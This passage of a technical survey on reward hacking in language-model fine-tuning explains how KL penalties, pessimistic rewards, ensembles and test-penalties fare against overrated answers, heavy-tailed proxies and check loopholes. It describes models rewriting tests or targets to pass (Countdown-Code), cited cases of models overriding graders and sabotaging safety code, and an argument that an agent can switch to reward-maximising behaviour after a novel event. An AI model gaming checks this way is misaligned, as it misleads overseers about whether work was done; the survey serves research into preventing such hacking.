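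Changing the reward corrects the model itself, and an error this common should fade quickly because it appears in nearly every group. In a long response, though, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so the model may need many examples before the mistaken step stands out from the sound ones around it. A learned critic could locate the step sooner, since its value estimate should drop where the reasoning goes wrong, but it must first learn accurate values, which also takes time.

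A KL penalty slows the correction, and it does so progressively. Consider only A and B, with a reward gap of g between them, and let x be how far the log-odds of A against B have fallen since training began. Differentiating the penalised objective shows that the penalty multiplies the push against A by

1 − β · x / g

At the reference policy x is zero, so the penalty initially has no effect. With g = 1 and β = 0.5, the push has halved by the time x reaches 1, and it vanishes at x = 2, where the model still gives A about 17 per cent of the time. Under the same penalty, an error that began at 1 per cent would end at about 0.14 per cent. The main delay for rare errors is therefore waiting for the model to make them, but the penalty itself can be the obstacle when an error is common in the reference policy. Resetting the reference to the current policy would remove the pull back towards A, and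 a second round at the same β would reduce A's frequency to about 3 per cent.

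## How well each placement withstands reward hacking

Learning from wrong answers depends on a check that catches them. In reward hacking the bad answer scores well, so there is no negative signal to learn from. Which kind of caution helps then depends on why the score is too high or too low. Four causes are worth separating:

- The proxy overrates an unfamiliar answer because its training data contain few answers like it.
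- The proxy underrates a good answer, often for the same reason.
- All the available reward models make the same error, for example because annotators like long answers.
- A check has a loophole that the model already tends to use.

### Errors in both directions from sparse data

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) call overrating bad answers Type I reward hacking and underrating good ones Type II. They study training on a fixed set of preference pairs, where chance alone can produce both types.

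For a dataset of any size, there is a problem with three possible answers in which DPO has at least a 10 per cent chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, whatever the value of β. This can happen when a bad answer appears exactly once in the data (a chance of about 37 per cent) and the annotator prefers it to an answer worth 1 more (27 per cent), which together have a probability of about 10 per cent. With only one comparison to fit, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model pushes the probabilities of the two answers further apart, so β does not stop it.

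χPO fails on the same kind of problem for β up to 1/3. Its guarantee assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, and here they come from elsewhere, as they do when a team reuses a public dataset.

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I, called POWER, trains against the worst reward that still fits the preferences. Like earlier methods of this kind, it adds a supervised loss on the preferred answers. It replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which doesn't penalize a well-documented answer just because the reference policy rarely gave it. POWER finds the best policy on the Type I problem. On a matching Type II problem, where the initial model was already the best available, it loses more than 0.2.

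That failure is to be expected, because pessimism only lowers scores and so can't rescue an answer whose score is already too low. In the example with three answers, suppose the proxy gives B 0.3 instead of 0.7 and scores C correctly at 0.1:

| Policy | Probability of B | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Maximise reward minus uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
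| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Every form of optimisation makes things worse here, and the strongest pull towards the reference policy does the least damage.

For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Training starts with the preference labels as given, then moves each one at a fixed speed γ towards the value at which the model would have nothing left to learn from it. The model's own preference moves towards the data at a speed m, which is higher for pairs that appear more often. If both speeds stayed constant, the model would close a fraction m/(m + γ) of the gap between its initial preference and the data. That is 9 per cent for a rare pair with m = γ/10, and 91 per cent for a pair that appears a hundred times as often. So the method keeps the model near its starting point only where data are scarce, whereas a KL penalty pulls it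 back regardless of how much data there is.

The team trained models with 8 billion parameters on a small and a large set of prompts. For each set they used either an existing preference dataset or pairs of the model's own answers. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length:

| Method | Small, existing | Small, own answers | Large, existing | Large, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
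| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did badly only where the answers came from other models, which fits the condition on its guarantee. Dynamic labels helped in all four settings. But these are scores for general quality from an automated judge, and they don't reveal how much of the gain came from fewer hacks of either type.

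### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty protects against reward hacking by discouraging the policy from making rare answers much more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely if the proxy reward's errors on rare answers are large enough. The result depends on the tail of the proxy reward, which is the probability P(r > t) that an answer from the reference policy scores above t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows, meaning that exp(at) · P(r > t) grows without limit for every a > 0.

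To exploit a heavy tail, a policy can pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers above it to c/t. Those answers score at least t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) )

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the cost stays near c. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, and the cost shrinks towards zero. For c = 10:

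| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL if P(r > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(r > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference policy in only one answer in 100,000, so its true reward is almost unchanged unless true rewards are also heavy-tailed. Since c can be any number, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward. Penalising KL divergence between the states visited has the same weakness.

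This proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the last row with the heavy tail, the reference policy gives an answer above the threshold once in 10¹⁸ draws, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly never produce one.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. If a proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, its highest scores can go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, even when the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality.

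Selecting answers at sampling time is also vulnerable to reward hacking. If errors in the proxy reward are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantiliser with a very small q would have this problem because it samples only from the highest-scoring answers.

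Existing reward models don't look heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but on this evidence heavy tails probably didn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that high errors tend to come with low quality.

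Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tail failure. If the proxy has a range of R, a standard inequality limits the gain in proxy reward to R · √(KL/2), which is 7 per cent of the range at a KL divergence of 0.01. A reward of 0 or 1 from a program avoids this failure, but it can still be hacked at larger divergences, just as C can win with a score of only 1.0. Capping extreme rewards can also create a new error, such as a trading program that has no reason to avoid enormous losses.

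Changing the divergence helps if the new one penalizes rare answers more heavily. Another standard inequality limits the gain to √(Var(r) · χ²), where Var(r) is the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed column above, χ² is about 100,000 at a threshold of 1,000 and 100 million at a threshold of 1,000,000, so the penalty for the trick grows with the threshold instead of shrinking. This protection requires a finite variance. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the chi-squared penalty also shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

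Total variation distance, which counts only how much probability has moved, is a worse choice than KL. In the example with three answers, a limit of 0.1 would let the probability of C rise from 0.01 to 0.11, and would allow the same increase even if C had started at one in a billion. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even when the reference policy is perfect.

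A designer can estimate some of this damage before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive what an ideal KL-penalised policy would earn from samples of the reference policy alone. With proxy reward r and true reward r\*, it is equivalent to

E_ref[r\* · exp(r/β)] / E_ref[exp(r/β)]

So a team could label a sample of ordinary answers, try different values of β on paper and discard a bad reward model without training anything. But the estimate only accounts for errors that appear in the sample. A sample of a hundred answers would miss C 37 per cent of the time, and would almost never include the kind of answer that heavy tails make dangerous.

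### A reference policy that only imitates people

So far we have treated the reference policy as safe. In a language model, it is a network that predicts human text, and it can give some probability to actions that people would never take. Suppose careful people never take a certain action, and a model of them gives it a probability of 0.001. By the usual training measure, the model is an excellent imitation. A new policy that matches the model exactly, and so takes the action once in a thousand times, has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

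Cohen and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning could exploit this in an extreme way. Their ideal imitator considers every program that could have produced the human behaviour, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that explains the past data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event occurs, and pursues maximum reward from then on. Past data can't separate the two because the event has never happened, so if the change takes Δ extra bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

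An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch. This adds roughly Δ · log 2 to the KL divergence, or about 14 when Δ = 20, no matter how long the agent then acts. More data on human behaviour hardly helps, because there will always be simple events that have never happened before. The argument matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work.

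No real system is an ideal imitator, so an experiment tested for the same pattern in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open-weight model, played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent's design guaranteed that its KL divergence from that policy stayed below a limit of 10 or 20 over a whole conversation.

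With a KL budget of 20, the agent, acting as a teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 10, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but was less successful. A language model acting as judge preferred the original Mixtral teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons with the budget-20 agent and 85 per cent with the budget-10 agent. A budget of 10 allows a behaviour to become about 22,000 times as likely as before, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student like this.

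When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, empty replies were as frequent or more so, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple, inhuman behaviour with little KL divergence, but it doesn't support the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons.

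The proposed remedy applies pessimism to the reference policy. It keeps all the imitators that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If an exact model of the people being imitated is among the plausible imitators, any policy is at least as far from the pessimistic imitator as from those people, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from them. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. They suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because its members might all miss the same plausible imitator.

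### Errors that every reward model shares

Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share, so removing one takes outside evidence. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a few hundred labelled examples of hacks. Their method repairs a model after RLHF:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from before and after RLHF, and train a new reward model to pick out the later ones. This approximates what RLHF taught the model to pursue.
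2. Split the new reward into thousands of small features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score.
3. Flag the features that raise the score of the labelled hacks by much more than they normally contribute.
4. Train the model again, with the flagged features removed from the reward or counted against the answer.

They compared this with simpler measures. One experiment had a known true reward, and a separate one measured how often a model refused harmless requests:

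| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Penalty on length | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The KL penalty helped a little, and penalising the flagged features closed most of the gap. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because only the new method had labelled hacks to work from, and the published table gives the KL penalty at a single strength. The two corrected rewards also came with a KL penalty, which kept the repaired model near the one RLHF had produced, so the experiment doesn't show whether a corrected reward would be enough without one. Beigi and colleagues point out that someone must already know what the hack looks like, so the method can't correct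 a hack that nobody has noticed.

### Loopholes in a check

With a verifiable reward, the proxy can be wrong because a program accepts something it should not. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly in a small environment. The model receives a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to combine into a target, such as 57. It returns one file with its solution and another with the program that tests it. Apart from a small part for correct formatting, the reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The model can therefore earn this reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test to accept anything, or changing the target to a number it can reach. *Countdown-Code* also checks each answer against the original puzzle, which gives a true reward that training never uses.

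Of eight open-weight models trained with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. When the other six were first fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, several learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of those solutions cheated, and the usual filter kept them because they passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B went from almost never cheating to cheating in 96 per cent of its answers, and its true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero. In a separate test with three smaller models, hacking started earlier when a larger share of the examples cheated.

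Ordinary decoding settings made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96 per cent of answers when it always chose the most likely token and 85 per cent when it sampled normally.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on this model. All of them brought cheating below 20 per cent, at very different cost:

| Remedy | What happened to true reward |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to touch the test | Fell to zero |
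| Milder instruction | Settled near 0.40 |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell at first, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before fine-tuning | Reached about 0.78, the highest |

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that allows the model to use the loophole, then removes that instruction afterwards. Models used the loophole almost every time when the instruction was present, but hardly ever after it was removed.

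The penalty reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 1 − p, with p equal to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, and their effect carried over to programming tasks outside the training environment. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share that cheated fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty grew. On harder problems from LeetCode, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. A language model classified these solutions, and it agreed reasonably well with human labels. The cheating took a different form in these tasks, where models wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code. Both the habit of cheating and its correction seem to generalise beyond one method.

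Even the largest of these penalties left a cheat with a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. GRPO makes this worse because, ignoring the small reward for formatting, its normalisation cancels the penalty in any group that contains only cheats and failures. The penalty can therefore discourage cheating only in groups that include an honest solution, so cheating should last longest on the puzzles the model can't solve.

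Such penalties also require detecting the hack. This is easy in Countdown-Code, because every hack changes a file and a simple comparison reveals the change, but hacks are rarely so easy to detect in real tasks. Penalising detected hacks may also teach a model to conceal them.

Larger models find similar loopholes when AI labs train them. Khalifa and colleagues cite 2025 research from OpenAI in which o3-mini learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions. They also cite 2025 research from Anthropic in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code.

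### When a KL penalty keeps a loophole open

A KL penalty is a doubtful defence against a loophole that the reference policy already uses. An honest solution and a successful cheat both earn a reward of 1, so ideal training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly 30 per cent of the time and cheats successfully 10 per cent of the time, a quarter of its rewarded answers are cheats, and ideal training keeps that share the same, whatever the penalty's strength β.

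Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why real training departs from this. They trained a tiny network (about 100,000 parameters) on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

All the problems share the network's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. At the start, about 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training lowered that share to 2.5 per cent. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent on average but varied widely between runs. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points. When every problem had its own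 copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems a wrong answer worked on.

In a simplified analysis, training makes a wrong answer more likely if the share of its probability that falls on problems whose checks accept it is larger than the model's overall pass rate. If that share is 60 per cent, training would make the wrong answer more likely while the model passes half its checks, and less likely once it passes 70 per cent.

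This determines whether a KL penalty helps or harms. When the wrong answer worked on only one problem in 64, training without a penalty nearly eliminated it, and accuracy reached 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy to 0.821. The penalty had restored the original share of wrong answers, which alone limits accuracy to about 0.87, and had preserved some answers that the check rejects. When a loophole works on every problem, the penalty should help, because training would otherwise make the loophole more common. A KL penalty is useful when the reference policy's mix of honest and dishonest successes is better than the mix that training would produce without it.

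Li and colleagues advise repairing the mistakes that a model repeats across problems. They compared two repairs to a check, each of which removed the same number of wrong answers. Removing a wrong answer that worked on every problem raised accuracy by 8 points more than removing scattered ones, and by 38 points more at a higher learning rate. They suggest that rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code is a loophole that works on every problem, which would explain why it spread so fast, but nobody has yet measured this in a full-sized language model.

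### Causes, placements and combinations

The table shows how well each placement withstands each cause of reward hacking. "Measured" means an experiment tested the effect, and "inferred" means the effect follows from the mechanism or the worked example.

| Cause | Reward | Value estimate | Policy regulariser | Decoding and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar answer scored too high | Ensembles and PET reduce hacking (measured) | Low values for unsupported text reduce it (measured) | A KL penalty or gradient regularisation can prevent collapse (measured), but heavy tails could defeat the KL penalty (inferred) | Moderate selection helps and too much harms (measured) |
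| Good answer scored too low | Pessimism makes it worse (inferred) | Pessimism makes it worse (inferred) | A strong pull limits the loss (inferred); dynamic labels raise overall quality (measured) | Selection discards the good answer (inferred) |
| Error shared by all reward models | Larger ensembles leave it in place (inferred); labelled hacks help remove it (measured) | Familiar text keeps its inflated value (inferred) | A KL penalty helps a little (measured) | Selection favours the error (inferred) |
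| Loophole the model already uses | Penalties on detected hacks work (measured) | No help once the loophole is familiar (inferred) | Harms if the loophole is narrow (measured), helps if it is universal (inferred) | Sampling normally helps slightly (measured); an independent check could reject hacks (inferred) |

Most tests of combinations pair a cautious reward with another method, with mixed results. Pessimistic ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimisation under PPO, whereas PET did worse with one. POWER improved when dynamic labels kept it near the initial model on rare pairs. Cautious rewards also worked well with selection. Ensembles and PET both improved best-of-N. Beigi and colleagues obtained about four-fifths of their gains with half the compute by selecting answers with the corrected reward and training the model to imitate them.

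Evidence on the other pairs is thinner. Robotics researchers have often combined penalties in the actor and the critic, but they measured returns, not hacking. Dai and colleagues' published method for unsupported tokens includes a KL penalty, but they did not test what each part contributes. None of these studies varies all four placements in one environment. Countdown-Code would suit such an experiment because its true reward is exact and takes almost no compute.
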